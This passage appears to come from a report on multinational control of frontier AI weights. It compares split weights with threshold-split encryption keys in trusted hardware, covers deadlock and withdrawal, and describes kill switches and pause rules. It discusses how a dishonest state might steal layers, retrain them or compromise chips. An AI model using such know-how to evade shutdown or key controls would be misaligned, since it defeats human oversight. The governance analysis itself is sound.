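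In tests on models of 0.5 and 1 billion weights, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the quality of predictions. With a change every 30 seconds, serving took about 3% longer and needed 10% more GPU memory. An attacker who had collected mismatched parts of the larger model still needed at least 60% of the computation required to train it from scratch. These tests were all simulations on a single machine, so the method has not yet been tested on real networks or against real attackers.

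The protection would also be weaker between states. Needing 60% of the training compute stops a volunteer, but not a government that could afford to train the model itself. The method assumes that any attacker controls only a small share of the machines, but Forethought's plan would put half of them in one country. Long and colleagues warn that nobody can inspect or disable the weights of such a model, which rules out some safety tests, though the members could still test its answers together.

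Speed is the other difficulty, since every token has to pass through all the sites in turn. If the route through five countries were 20,000 kilometres long, one user could get at most 10 tokens per second. Long and colleagues cite 6 tokens per second for the Petals network running a model with 70 billion weights.

Splitting a model's weights between five states normally creates a five-of-five rule, in which all five must take part, because the model can't run if any layer is missing. Spare copies make a three-of-five rule possible, but they also make the parts less secret. For example, the states could divide the model into ten equal parts and give each part to a different group of three states. Each state would then hold 60% of the model, and any two would hold 90% between them. Those two might need fairly little compute to rebuild the last tenth. If the states split a key under a three-of-five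 rule instead, any two of them would learn nothing about the key from their shares.

### Keeping whole weights in trusted hardware

States could instead store the whole encrypted model at every site and divide only the key. When enough of them agree, each sends its part of the key to a trusted execution environment that has passed attestation. The chips there put the key together, decrypt the weights and run the model. Tokens need to cross a border only if the customer is abroad, so the model runs at nearly its normal speed.

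| | Split weights | Encrypted whole weights |
|---|---|---|
| What each state holds | Some of the layers | The whole model in unreadable form and a part of the key |
| Speed over long distances | Slow for each user | Close to normal |
| What a dishonest state would attack | The missing layers, by theft or retraining | The chips on its own territory |
| Whom the others must trust | Most of the participants | The chip maker and whoever guards the site |
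| Evidence so far | Training runs of up to 8 billion weights, far below the frontier | Commercial confidential computing, but no prototype of joint control by states |

The drawback is that the system's security depends on the hardware. A chip maker that misused its signing keys could make a false chip look genuine, and the states would then send their parts of the key to a machine that leaks them. Most of the likely chips come from Nvidia, which has to obey American law. The system is meant to restrain the US, but in Forethought's project the US would host half of the data centres and also have power over the company that vouches for the chips.

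Some researchers propose a separate security processor that destroys its secrets if someone opens its sealed enclosure. They recommend open designs, which experts from every member state could examine. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they are confident that some version is feasible, but strong physical security could take several years. In the meantime, members could post guards from several countries at every site. The guards couldn't stop an army, but they could warn the other members to withhold their keys.

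Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption let machines compute with data they can't read, so in principle members could avoid trusting either a chip maker or a site. Long and colleagues consider the extra computation and communication prohibitive at scale. Trusted hardware is more practical for serving a frontier model across continents, provided the members can accept that a host might eventually break its security.

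### Deadlock, withdrawal and emergencies

Joint control could easily halt a project. A member might withhold its part of the key over an unrelated trade dispute, or its key server might be offline. If each of five servers is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, requiring all five parts of the key makes the model unavailable about 5% of the time. Requiring any three reduces that to about 0.001%. A lower threshold therefore prevents most outages caused by technical failures and keeps a single government from blocking the model for political reasons, but three governments in a shared dispute with the other two could still block it.

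The project could also require joint approval only for important steps. Members might approve a model once, for example, and let the sites serve it for a month without asking again, though this would weaken the protection during that month. Forethought would let a simple majority make routine decisions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls multiparty control of training speculative, partly because nobody has worked out what should happen when a government doesn't answer.

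States can cope with a member's withdrawal more easily if they have split the encryption key than if they have split the model's weights. If any three of five key parts are enough to decrypt the weights, the four remaining states can still decrypt them, encrypt them again with a new key, and delete the copies encrypted with the old one. The departing state keeps an encrypted file and one part of the old key, which are useless unless two other states help it. If the states had split the weights instead, and the departing state held the only copy of some layers, the others would have to retrain those layers.

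But if the US left Forethought's project, it would take more than its part of the key. It would also take half of the computing power and probably many of the researchers, who would know how to train a successor model. Joint control protects existing weights, so it would delay the US only until it had trained new ones. To address this, Forethought proposes that members agree not to train frontier models elsewhere and that countries outside the arrangement lose access to AI-related trade. That threat would be much more effective against a small economy such as New Zealand than against the United States.

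Under Forethought's plan, six of the nine founding members would have to agree to decrypt the weights. Six governments can't meet within minutes in an emergency, so stopping the system needs a different rule from starting it. The plan would give the leader of every founding member access to kill switches at the data centres. If each leader can act alone, the project can be stopped quickly, but any one of the nine governments could also halt it for a bad reason. A compromise would be to let any member pause the system for 24 hours and require a majority to extend the pause.

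Forethought thinks the US might refuse the kill switches. It mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the GPUs and can destroy only those. If the US owned half, the other eight founders could never destroy more than half. Stopping early is most useful while the danger is still uncertain, but they would also hesitate to destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips over a suspicion. A pause that costs little is more likely to be used in time. Either way, the switch affects only the project's own machines, so a member that has already extracted the readable weights can run them elsewhere.
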